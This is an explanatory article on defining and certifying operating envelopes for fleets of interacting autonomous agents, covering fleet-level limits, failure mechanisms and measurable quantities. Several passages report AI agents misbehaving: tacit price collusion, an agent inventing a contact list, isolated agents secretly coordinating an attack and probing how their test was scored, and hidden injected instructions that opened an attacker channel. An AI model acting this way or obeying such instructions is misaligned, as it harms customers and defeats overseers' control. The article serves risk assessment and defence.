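# Defining and certifying operating envelopes for fleets of interacting autonomous agents

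## What an operating envelope is and why a fleet needs its own

An operating envelope is the written set of measurable conditions within which a system may run. In aviation, where the idea has been used for decades, pilots learn the range of speeds, altitudes and loads an aircraft can bear and stay within it. Engineers later applied the idea to self-driving cars and ships, and more recently to artificial intelligence (AI) in general. Nearly all of these envelopes describe a single machine. But drones, trading programs and software agents often work in groups, where what one does changes what the others can safely do. A regulator or developer approving such a group therefore needs conditions for the group as well as for each agent.

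An agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A fleet is all the agents whose actions affect one another in a shared setting, whether one operator runs them or many. This is broader than the everyday meaning, which suggests a single owner. Two rival firms' robotaxis at the same junction belong to one fleet, because each can block the other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, uses nearly the same definition for software. It calls a system multi-agent when more than one agent operates and the agents can affect what the others do or know. Every running copy of a design counts as a separate agent, and the link between two agents can be as slight as a file that both edit.

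### The envelope of a single system

The most developed operating envelope for a single automated system comes from driving. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering association's standard vocabulary for driving automation, calls it the operational design domain (ODD) and defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. In one of the standard's examples, a vehicle's ODD is a military base with defined boundaries, in daylight only, at no more than 25 miles per hour. An inspector could check these conditions with a map, a light meter and a speedometer.

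The edge of an ODD is less sharp than this example suggests. SAE International also describes a highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. If the paint is worn for a short stretch, the feature keeps driving by using a digital map and the vehicle ahead. If the lines stay hidden for longer, it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over. The standard does not treat every brief lapse in a condition as an exit from the ODD, so the length of a lapse can matter as much as the fact that it happened.

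*Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance from a University of York programme on autonomous systems, sets out what a developer must demonstrate after writing down a vehicle's operating conditions. The vehicle must operate safely within those conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. More generally, the state an agent or fleet must enter when it leaves its envelope is called the fallback state.

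This scheme can apply to systems other than cars. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that auditors were testing general properties of AI models without asking where the models would be used, and that the models had too many possible uses for anyone to evaluate the risks. She proposed an ODD for AI with five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could come (such as its data, model or interface), protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. She compared this to type certification in aviation, where an authority approves a particular design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

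*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) recounts how the European Union's aviation agency adapted the driving definition to any machine-learning component. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses the term for the target environment of AI systems in general. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies it to agents that run on large language models, and adds that an envelope can encode permission as well as ability. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy may bar it from doing so at certain hours. If it crosses during those hours, every later guarantee that assumed the robot was within its ODD no longer holds, and the system must go to its fallback state.

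*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* acknowledges that the concept is still not well defined, and uses it sometimes for the conditions a designer would ideally want and sometimes for those that engineers can actually specify. Limits on position, speed or weather are easy to state, but a neural network may handle some inputs badly even within those limits. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, attribute much of the difficulty to the way conditions depend on one another. An expert can often give the range of a single parameter, such as an aircraft's altitude, but it is far harder to write down beforehand how a safe landing speed varies with weather and visibility. They propose deriving the ODD from records instead. Their method scores any new condition by its closeness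 to conditions already recorded as acceptable, and counts it as inside the ODD when the score reaches a threshold.

In a fleet, the conditions that depend on one another include the behaviour of the other agents.

### Why individual limits do not add up

Suppose ten devices share a supply with a capacity of 60 units, and each device may draw up to 10. Six devices at full draw use all of the capacity, and a seventh overloads the supply even though no device has exceeded its limit. An inspector who checked the devices one by one would pass them all. The individual limits guarantee only that the total draw is at most 100 units, but preventing an overload requires keeping it to at most 60.

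One repair is to cut each device's limit to 6, but this leaves capacity unused when few devices run. If only three are running, they may draw 18 units between them, although the supply could give each its full 10 and still have half its capacity to spare. The repair also fails if an eleventh device is added, because the permitted total rises to 66, above the supply's capacity of 60. A safe limit for each device therefore depends on how many devices the fleet has.

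Putting a limit on total load into each device's own envelope is not enough. An ODD may include traffic conditions, so perhaps it could also require the device to run only while the total load is below 60. But if all ten devices read the same meter at the same moment, they all stop together, find the load at zero, and all start again. They also need a rule about which of them gives way, and that rule has to be set above the level of the single device.

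Australian electricity networks have this problem with rooftop solar panels, and they address it with dynamic operating envelopes. AEMO, the Australian energy market operator, defines a dynamic operating envelope as a changing limit on the power a customer may export or import at the connection point. The local network company calculates the limit. In South Australia, according to IEEFA's *How rapid implementation of flexible exports could maximise rooftop solar* (2024), the company sends each participating solar inverter an envelope of up to 10 kilowatts, a day ahead and in five-minute steps, based on what the local network can carry. Each household still receives its own limit, but that limit now comes from a calculation about the group. CSIRO, the national science agency, finds that the industry typically gives everyone an equal share, which is simple to run but may leave capacity unused,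 much as the flat limit of 6 did.

Combined risk is harder to assess when there are no quantities to add up. *Safety is Non-Compositional*, a 2026 paper on AI systems, proves that two agents can reach a forbidden capability by combining what they have, even if neither can reach it alone. This can happen when the capability requires two things at once and each agent has only one of them. For example, one agent in an office might be able to read customer records but not send anything outside, while another can send messages but not open the records. If the two are linked, they can leak the records.

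*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different construction. One agent never requests to run a program, and the other halts harmlessly on every input when it is alone, but together they can end up calling a dangerous program. Both results prove that safe agents can form an unsafe system, so we cannot in general infer that a fleet is safe because each of its agents is. They do not establish how often real fleets fail this way.

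On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the robotaxi company's own account, explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check before proceeding. This is sensible caution for a single car. That day, however, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests came close enough together to create a backlog. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed, which made the jam worse. Waymo attributes most of the gridlock to the outage itself, which seems fair. The company had set up the confirmation procedure during its early deployment, and it wrote afterwards that it was revising the procedure to suit its present scale. The fleet had exceeded the capacity to answer its requests,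 a limit that no individual car's ODD included.

Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis that day, according to a commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Somebody may have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult when remote assistance treats every car as independent.

### Limits on the agent, the fleet and the setting

A limit can apply to an agent, a fleet, or a setting. "No device draws more than 10 units" applies to each agent, while "These devices together draw no more than 60 units" applies to the fleet. "Nobody uses this line while the repair crew is on it" applies to the setting, so it covers anyone who might use the line, including devices that no one had counted.

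California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules for self-driving vehicles in April 2026 that contain all of these. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must identify the ODD and certify that its vehicles cannot operate autonomously outside it, which is a limit on the agent. The department may also order a "reduction in daily fleet" in a given area, a power listed separately from the power to shrink the ODD. Emergency officials can limit the setting by closing off an area with an electronic message, after which the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), vehicles inside must exit and no more may enter.

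Unlike the other limits, the limit on fleet size appears only as a remedy, which looks like a gap after the San Francisco outage. A manufacturer needs new approval before it raises the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour, enters a new area, changes its hours or adds a vehicle model, but the list of such changes doesn't include increasing the number of vehicles. Going by that list alone, a company could multiply its fleet tenfold under the same permit, and the department would step in only once it had grounds for a restriction.

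### Who can hold a fleet to its limit

A fleet limit needs someone who can measure the total and someone who can reduce it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents, which gives a way to tell whether such a party exists.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and controls the medium in which they interact. If it owned all ten devices in the example, it could read the total from its own records and switch some of them off. Under federated governance, several organisations keep control of their own agents but accept shared rules, which they either agree among themselves or take from a mediating party. The solar scheme works roughly this way. Customers accept the moving limit through their connection agreement, and the network company calculates it. A household couldn't calculate the limit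 itself because it doesn't know how much the whole street is exporting.

Open environments have no central authority. Participants may adopt common standards voluntarily, but strangers distrust each other by default, and each must verify or contain every interaction itself. An operator can still cap its own agents, but it cannot see other participants' agents or remove one that pushes the fleet past its limit. A limit on the whole fleet therefore depends on whoever runs the underlying infrastructure, if anyone does, and on whether they are willing to enforce it.

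A customer's decision can move an organisation into a new tier, although Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters a tier by its own decision to deploy there. Their warning about customer service shows how this can happen. A company may build a system for human customers and class it as singular, and then a customer sends an AI agent to talk to it. The fleet now includes an agent that the company neither built nor governs, so the limits it worked out for its own agents no longer describe the fleet.

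### What a certificate attests

Certification means that a named body attests, on stated evidence, that a stated claim holds under stated conditions. With California's deployment permit, for example, the DMV attests that operation poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury under the approved application's conditions on ODD, road types, days and hours. For most vehicles, the evidence includes at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads throughout the intended ODD, along with a safety case, which is a structured argument for the system's safety with supporting evidence.

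The same rules also use "certify" in another sense, when they have manufacturers certify many things about their own vehicles. The department weighs these signed statements from an interested party as part of the application, and its approval is the attestation.

A certificate for a fleet would need to include a claim about the fleet as a whole. For the ten devices, the claim might be that their total load stays at or below 60 units, provided that no more than ten devices of this model are on this supply and the network company can measure the load and disconnect a device within a minute. Testing one device, however many times, could not establish this. In an open environment, it is also hard to identify a body with access to the necessary evidence.

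### Drones, trading programs and language-model agents

One operator may have dozens of drones over the same streets. Aviation authorities already restrict how many drones one person may supervise, which sets a precedent for numerical limits on fleets.

Automated trading programs owned by competing firms place and cancel orders on an exchange faster than a person could approve them. The exchange mediates between the programs in this fleet because every order passes through it, and it can halt trading for all of them at once.

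A language-model agent is a large language model inside software that lets it plan a step, carry it out with tools such as a web browser or code editor, observe the result and repeat. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connected such agents on purpose, although agents working for different employees could already interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

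## Finding the ways a fleet fails while every agent obeys its limits

Before setting a limit for a fleet, a regulator or developer has to list the ways the fleet could cause harm, which engineers call hazard identification. Assessors of a single machine usually ask what happens if a part breaks or the machine leaves its envelope. For a fleet, they start by assuming that every agent works as designed and stays inside its own limits, then look for harms that could still occur, since the individual envelopes cannot prevent those.

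The assessor first maps which agents affect which others, and through what channels. They then check each link for five mechanisms: overload of a shared resource, common-cause failure, amplification through feedback, the spread of errors or malicious instructions, and joint conduct that nobody authorised.

### Mapping who affects whom

Listing the pairs of agents that exchange messages soon becomes unmanageable, since 1,200 agents make 719,400 possible pairs. It also misses agents that affect each other without exchanging messages, as the ten devices on one supply do. It is easier to list the media through which agents can affect one another, such as a network, a file store, a marketplace, a power line or a stretch of road. Reid and colleagues call these media the substrate. A shared folder is one entry on the map, however many agents can write to it.

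For each medium, the assessor records which agents can change it, which can observe it and who could cut it off. If it carries messages, the assessor also checks whether sender and recipient interpret them the same way. Reid and colleagues describe a coffee order with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent prepares 18 crates for 3 July, even though each has handled the record correctly by its own conventions.

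Two agents that run on the same language model or use the same weather feed can fail together even if neither affects the other, so the map also needs a line from each agent to whatever it depends on. The map is hard to complete when the agents belong to several firms, because a firm usually cannot see which models the others use unless their shared rules require disclosure.

### Overload of a shared resource

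Like the ten devices on one supply, agents can overload a shared resource even when each stays within its own limit. The overload disrupts every agent, including those that used little. Reid and colleagues describe an organisation that gives a team of agents a shared daily allowance of paid calls to an online service. No agent has a reason to save calls for the others, so the team uses up the allowance early and all work stops until the next day.

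When the resource renews itself, even a small excess can destroy it. Suppose five agents, each limited to 15 units per harvest, share a stock of 100 units that doubles between harvests but never grows beyond 100. They can take 10 units each indefinitely, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If each takes 12, which is still within the limit, the stock falls to 80 before the second harvest and to 40 before the third, less than the 60 units they would take.

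GovSim, a benchmark that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, has groups of language models share a resource in scenarios about fishing, pasture and pollution. The models had neutral instructions and could have chosen a sustainable strategy, but Reid and colleagues report that in most rounds they quickly exhausted the resource. This shows that a group can use up a resource even when no member is instructed to take too much. It does not give a failure rate for today's agents, because the resources were simulated and the models were from 2024.

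To check for overload, the assessor adds up what all the agents are allowed to take at once and compares the total with the resource's capacity and rate of renewal. Human attention is also a resource, as Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests showed.

### Common-cause failure

Operators often give several agents the same task so that one can catch another's mistakes. Suppose each of three fraud checkers misses one fraud in 20. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one fraud in 8,000. If they run the same model and share its blind spots, all three can miss the same one in 20, and the extra checkers catch nothing the first one missed. An inspector who tests the checkers one at a time cannot tell these situations apart, because each checker misses one fraud in 20 in both.

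Language models' errors are far from independent. Kim and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A system that takes a vote among models would count that agreement as confirmation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report from the Gradient Institute, points out that models from different makers often share a basic design, much of their training data and similar training methods. Buying the second checker from another supplier may therefore help less than the buyer expects.

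For this mechanism, the assessor starts with the models, data feeds, suppliers and rules on the map, supposes that each in turn fails or gives a wrong answer, and counts the agents that would go wrong together.

### Amplification through feedback

When the first in a single-lane line of automated vehicles slows slightly, the one behind it slows in response, and the slowdown travels backwards along the line. If each vehicle slows by 5% more than the one ahead, the slowdown after *n* vehicles is 1.05ⁿ times its original size. After 50 vehicles it is about 11 times larger, so if the leader slows by 2 km/h, the vehicle at the back slows by about 23 km/h. If each vehicle instead slows by 5% less than the one ahead, the slowdown after 50 vehicles is only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, times its original size.

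An inspector who tested one vehicle behind another would see it slow by 2.1 km/h when the leader slowed by 2, and might well approve it. Every vehicle may also stay within its limits on braking and following distance. The harm depends on the 5% increase from each vehicle to the next and on the length of the line. With only ten vehicles, the 2 km/h slowdown grows to just 3.3 km/h. A real line is less regular, because a vehicle's response varies with speed, spacing and how abruptly the one ahead brakes. But this compounding explains why a difference too small to matter in one vehicle can make a long line unsafe.

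In a market, the disturbance can feed back to its source. Reid and colleagues imagine a few companies selling insurance or energy to customers who all use shopping agents. One company cuts its price slightly, and a large number of agents switch to it at once. The company raises its price in response, the agents all move to whichever rival is now cheapest, and that rival raises its price in turn. Together the agents keep the market from settling, even though each has found its customer the best offer available.

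This example is hypothetical, but automated markets have had severe feedback failures. Researchers have named automated trading as one contributor to the 2010 Flash Crash, which temporarily wiped roughly $1 trillion off US share values.

The assessor checks whether an agent amplifies or dampens a small change, and whether the agent's response can return to it as a new signal.

### Spread of errors and malicious instructions

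A false statement can pass from agent to agent while each one acts reasonably on what it received. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event. One, running OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another, running Claude Sonnet, to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed.

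The four agents each spent more than eight hours of working time over four days searching for a list that people repeatedly told them did not exist. Creating a file and reading a shared folder were both ordinary, permitted actions. The agents ran on models from different companies, so using a variety of models did not prevent this failure.

Errors near the start of a chain of agents seem to matter most. Barrak (2025) studied a system in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

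Malicious instructions can spread the same way. An agent that reads public web pages may treat a command in the text as if it came from its owner and pass it on to other agents. Riegler and Gautam (2026) counted 506 attempts to plant such commands in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. The count does not show how many agents obeyed, but it suggests that anyone assessing agents that read public text should expect hostile input.

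For each link that carries information, the assessor asks who can write to it and whether the receiving agent checks what it reads against any outside source.

### Joint conduct that nobody authorised

Agents can also settle into behaviour that suits all of them and harms someone else. The best-studied case is pricing. Competing sellers who agree to keep prices high form a cartel, which is generally illegal. Under tacit collusion, customers pay the same high prices even though the sellers have no agreement, because each seller keeps its price high expecting the others to match any cut.

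Language models told only to maximise profit can end up charging more than the competitive price. Fish and colleagues ran the first such experiment with GPT-4, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes its design. Two agents, acting as sellers, set prices for 300 rounds. They could see each other's past prices but could not communicate, and they did not know how demand depended on price. Prices settled above the competitive level. The researchers then reran some finished runs from an earlier point, after replacing an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. Prices came out higher, which suggests that reasoning about price wars was part of the cause.

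In the newest experiment, from October 2026, Lee (*Who Leads and Who Collects*, 2026) gave each of four sellers a language model, a cost of 1.00 per unit and a permitted price range of 0 to 5. The competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone, is 1.33. A cartel would charge 2.05. Each seller has a strong incentive to undercut the cartel price. If one drops to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 per round, and each rival's profit falls to 0.08, about what every seller earns under competition.

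The agents received a table of the previous 20 rounds and their own short notes, and again could not communicate. Lee ran each market 20 times for 200 rounds and scored the last 50 rounds with a collusion index:

Collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A market with competitive profits scores 0 and a perfect cartel scores 1. Four Claude sellers scored 0.79 on average, four Gemini sellers 0.72, and four DeepSeek sellers 0.24. Four GPT sellers scored −0.15 because in 14 of the 20 runs their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so far above even the cartel price that many customers stopped buying. A regulator who watched only profits would have mistaken these markets for competitive ones.

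The permitted price range did not prevent any of this. Lee used each provider's cheapest model at its lowest reasoning setting, so the ranking may not hold for larger models. Markets that mixed the models were not significantly less collusive on average.

Part of the explanation is a common cause, the shared model. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model, so sellers with the same model began at the same high price without having to search for it. Four of the all-Gemini runs ended with prices fixed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

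More sellers should make collusion harder, but it is unclear how many are enough. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 agents told to maximise long-run profit. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and only 3% with five. Giving two sellers unequal access to past prices cut their figure to 7%. In Lee's four-seller markets, DeepSeek agents ended about 13% above the competitive price, close to the 11% for DeepSeek-R1, but Claude agents ended about 44% above it. A rule that treated any four-seller market as safe would therefore be unreliable.

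The wording of the instructions also affects prices. Garra repeated the two-seller experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. When the instructions stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% when they mentioned that a lower price can increase sales. Adding a regulatory warning to the instructions reduced the excess but did not eliminate it.

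Agents can collude without a large model or concealed reasoning. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes tacit collusion with a small open model, in experiments where the agents initially believed that prices should be near the competitive level. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), a test of nine models, GPT-5 kept prices above the competitive level with both two and three sellers. With three sellers, its written reasoning also matched its behaviour more closely than any other model's.

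These are all simple laboratory markets. The field evidence comes from older pricing software that does not use language models. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins at German petrol stations rose by roughly 36% in local markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted this software. In markets with two stations, margins rose only when both had adopted it, so a trial at a single station would have missed the effect.

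An assessor looking for this mechanism asks what outcome would serve all the agents' objectives while harming someone else, and whether the agents can observe one another well enough to sustain it.

### How the mechanisms fit published lists

The five mechanisms describe how harm arises through a link. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts failures by what the agents are trying to achieve. A failure to cooperate is miscoordination when the agents have the same goal and conflict when their goals differ. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as in a market.

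They add seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- **Information asymmetries:** some agents hold information that others lack.
- **Network effects:** a small change in the agents or their connections can change the behaviour of the whole group.
- **Selection pressures:** training, or competition for users, favours undesirable behaviour.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that adapt to one another produce feedback loops.
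- **Commitment and trust:** agents cannot make credible promises, so they miss beneficial agreements.
- **Emergent agency:** the group acquires goals or abilities that no member has.
- **Multi-agent security:** groups of agents create new kinds of attack and new weaknesses.

The Gradient Institute's reports are more for the organisation that deploys the agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* lists six failures that can occur within one organisation: cascading errors, poor communication, shared blind spots, conformity, mistaken models of what other agents know, and mixed motives.

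In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues separate failures from the conditions that make them more likely. They name ten such conditions for agents under one organisation, including handovers in free text, a shared model, agents that act faster than people can review, and no check of the final result against the original task. Nine more become important when several organisations share rules, including words that mean different things to different firms, many agents reacting to the same signal, and commitments that one firm cannot reverse alone.

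| Mechanism | Hammond and colleagues | Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Overload of a shared resource | Conflict (social dilemmas) | Shared resource management failure |
| Common-cause failure | Network effects (correlated failures) | Model monoculture; correlated decision-making |
| Amplification through feedback | Destabilising dynamics | Destabilising dynamics |
| Spread of errors or instructions | Network effects; multi-agent security | Cascading failures and infection; shared-understanding drift |
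| Unauthorised joint conduct | Collusion | Algorithmic collusion |

Miscoordination has no row of its own, but Reid and colleagues cite a study that traced roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to it. The map should therefore record how the sender and receiver each interpret a message.

Both groups hold that testing agents separately cannot establish that the system is safe, and they recognise much the same dangers, as the table shows. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Reid and colleagues draw on the earlier taxonomy and on their institute's previous report, whose worked examples are invented. In one, an agent misreads 10.5K units as 105K on a sales chart, and other agents then order materials, factory shifts and lorries for ten times the real demand.

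The 2026 report adds experiments and real cases but acknowledges that data on real failures are scarce, partly because companies want to protect their reputations. The evidence justifies checking for all five mechanisms but is too limited to rank them by how often they occur.

### Testing the claim that agents do not interact

A map of the links between agents can leave out links that its makers didn't think of. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking ability in separate environments. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. METR found that about 700 of them went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.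 Earlier accounts had put the number of attackers at one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI confirmed METR's figure.

These agents were not obeying their limits, so the incident is not an example of harm from a compliant fleet, but it does show how badly a map can be wrong. The design described 1,200 separate agents, each with its own task, but in practice they formed one fleet. An assessment based on that design would have missed every mechanism that requires a link between agents.

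Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the work that more than 50 agents had posted on the board within a few hours of the first message. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack, in their written reasoning, was to learn how the test was scored. Greenblatt also cites OpenAI's statement that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so the assumption of isolation had been false for about two months.

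Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of only six days investigating at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in. Their account is therefore much stronger evidence that the agents communicated than of why OpenAI failed to prevent it.

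An assessor should ask for evidence that two agents are not linked, just as they would for a claim that a brake works. A simple test is to put a harmless, unique phrase in one agent's working files and then search the other agents' records for it. Finding the phrase shows that there is a link, but not finding it shows only that this phrase did not travel during this test. The assessor can also look for supposedly separate agents that make the same unusual mistake at the same time, although a shared model could also cause this. Where the evidence of isolation is weak, it is safer to draw the link and check it for all five mechanisms.

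## Choosing what to limit and writing it down

After identifying how a fleet could cause harm, an assessor needs quantities to measure and limit. Most of these are fleet-level variables, which describe the group rather than any single agent.

In a hypothetical fleet, three manufacturers each run 100 purchasing agents on one online market for machine parts. Each agent can search listings, request quotes and place orders. It can commit up to 10,000 euros an hour, so the 300 agents together can commit 3 million euros an hour. The same language model runs 180 of them. Five people supervise the fleet, two at each of two companies and one at the third. Governance is federated because all three companies have accepted the market's rules, and the market's operator can refuse any order.

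### Eight quantities to consider

A cap on the number of active agents guards against overload. The market can count the accounts that have acted in the past minute, but a company can keep this count low by running several agents through one account. But if each account gets its own allowance, the company gains by opening more accounts. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to about 17,000 human owners. Tying each account to a verified owner exposes the extra accounts, but it doesn't reveal how many agents share an account.

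Density is the number of agents per unit of whatever they share, such as drones per square kilometre or bidding agents per part. It matters when overload or feedback is local. An operator can hide crowding by averaging over many units. If 90 agents bid on one part and none bid on the next 29, the average is only three per part, so the limit should apply to the most crowded unit.

The rate of interaction is the number of orders, quotes or messages per second. Capping it slows feedback and the spread of errors, which gives people time to notice problems. The market can measure the rate from time stamps, but a company can pack fifty orders into one message, so the market should count the orders too. Agents may also move to a channel the market doesn't run. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by Zenity Labs, a security firm, in which hidden instructions led an agent to open a new chat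 channel and accept messages from an attacker there.

The number of counterparties per agent (other agents it can send content to) affects how far an error or malicious instruction can spread. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models a fleet in which each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.8 others through shared tools and credentials, so outbreaks die out. If each compromised agent also persuades 0.4 others by message, the total rises to 1.2, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 31% of the fleet. This total corresponds to the amplification factor (R), the average number of further harmful actions that one harmful action triggers in other agents. An inspector who checked only the tools and credentials would have passed the fleet. The figures are illustrative, and adding them assumes that a persuaded agent spreads the problem by both routes.

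An inspector can count each agent's counterparties from its permissions, including its access to shared files. An average can mislead here too. If 299 agents each communicate only with one central agent, the average is just under two counterparties, but one bad message from the central agent can reach all the others.

Total exposure is the amount the fleet could lose or commit without being able to recover it. Individual spending limits control it poorly. *EAIR* (2026) reports tests in which agents shared a quarterly cap of $40 on payments, and each could approve up to $20 alone. Total payments exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs. In 47 of those, several agents made payments that were each permitted but together went over it. In 33 of the 48, the agent that broke the cap could already see the running total.

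The problem grows with the number of agents. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for a company willing to risk $250,000 in a trading day. A price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. Ten agents stayed within the company's tolerance, but 50 agents reached 2.4 times that amount on average and 1,000 reached 48 times, although every order was within the $50,000 limit.

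To measure exposure, the market adds up the orders and subtracts what the buyers could recover, for example by cancelling. Agents can get around a limit per order by splitting a large order into small ones, but they can't get around a limit on the total this way. Mislabelling orders is more effective than splitting them. When colluding agents in Mohammadi's simulation labelled final transfers as refundable, exposure exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. The market should classify each order itself and treat any order it cannot classify as the costliest type.

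The share of agents running one model indicates the risk of common-cause failure. It is 60% in the purchasing fleet. Adding agents at the same share does not reduce the risk, since 1,800 agents in a fleet of 3,000 could make the same mistake together. Nagaraj and Lee recommend a register of each agent's model, prompts, tools and credentials. Companies can make a fleet look diverse by registering brand names that conceal a common model. Even an accurate figure may understate the risk, since different models often make the same mistakes. Nagaraj and Lee also prove that in their mathematical model, agents with nothing in common still suffer losses together if they rely on one another more under stress. No experiment has tested whether real agents do this.

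Letting agents create more agents can undermine any cap on their number. If each of the 300 agents started one copy an hour, and the copies did the same, there would be 4,800 agents after four hours. The market can limit how many agents each one may start, how many generations may follow and how long each agent may run. The time limit also covers agents that keep running after the one that started them has stopped.

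*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes legal controls that would register every copy of an agent and give it no wider permissions than its creator has. An agent and two copies, each with a 10,000-euro limit, could still commit 30,000 euros between them. The paper also proposes ceilings for the whole collection of agents, which would prevent this. But a company could evade these ceilings by hiring an agent from an outside service and registering it as a tool.

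The supervision ratio is the number of agents one human supervisor is responsible for at a time. Capping it helps keep supervisors from being overloaded. The purchasing fleet averages 60 agents per supervisor, but the company with only one supervisor has 100. Workload also matters, because if each agent sends one request an hour and a supervisor needs two minutes to judge it, 60 agents create two hours of work every hour. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum review load per person, along with records of how long requests wait. A company can make its ratio look better by counting off-duty staff, and can shorten the queue by approving requests unread. Planting known errors among the requests shows whether supervisors still catch them.

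Who can take these measurements depends on the governance tier:

| Quantity | One organisation governs all | Several share rules, as on the parts market | Nobody governs the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number active | The operator | The market, if all agents register | Each operator, for its own agents |
| Density | The operator | The market, for each part | Whoever runs each site, for that site |
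| Rate of interaction | The operator | The market, for traffic it carries | Whoever runs each channel, for that channel |
| Counterparties per agent | The operator, from permissions | The market for its own channels; companies for the rest | Each operator, for its own agents |
| Total exposure | The operator, from its accounts | The market for its own orders; companies for purchases elsewhere | Each operator, for its own agents |
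| Share on one model | The operator | The market, if companies disclose their models | Nobody in full; suppliers see some use of their own models |
| Creation of agents | The operator | Companies, with checks against the market's register | Each operator, for its own agents |
| Supervision ratio | The operator, from staff records | Companies, with audits by the market | Each operator, for its own staff |

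### Choosing the form of each limit

A fixed limit is easy to publish and check. A varying limit can use more of the available capacity, as the solar scheme does, but someone has to calculate it and deliver it on time. If an update fails to arrive, the agents need to fall back on a fixed limit low enough to be safe in any conditions.

A spending limit also needs a period over which spending is counted. A short period catches sudden bursts, but an attacker can spread its orders across several resets. In Mohammadi's simulation, a budget that reset each period let through 72% of an attack spread over three periods. Checking both an hourly and a daily total guards against bursts and slower attacks.

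Whether to refuse an action or only issue a warning depends mainly on whether anyone can reverse the action. Nagaraj and Lee argue that if harm is complete the moment it occurs, monitoring leaves no time to react and only prevention can help. In one version of Mohammadi's simulation, a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses or restricts activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, halted the fleet once losses reached the company's tolerance. With instant information, losses ended 3% above the tolerance, but when the information arrived 50 time steps late, they reached 2.2 times the tolerance. Checking the total before each order kept all 300 runs within the tolerance but turned away business. The check admitted all the routine orders before the price alert, but only 14% of the rush that followed.

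Warnings suit quantities that change slowly or do little damage before someone responds. A waiting period can make them useful for orders too. If an order becomes binding only after ten minutes, a supervisor has time to cancel it.

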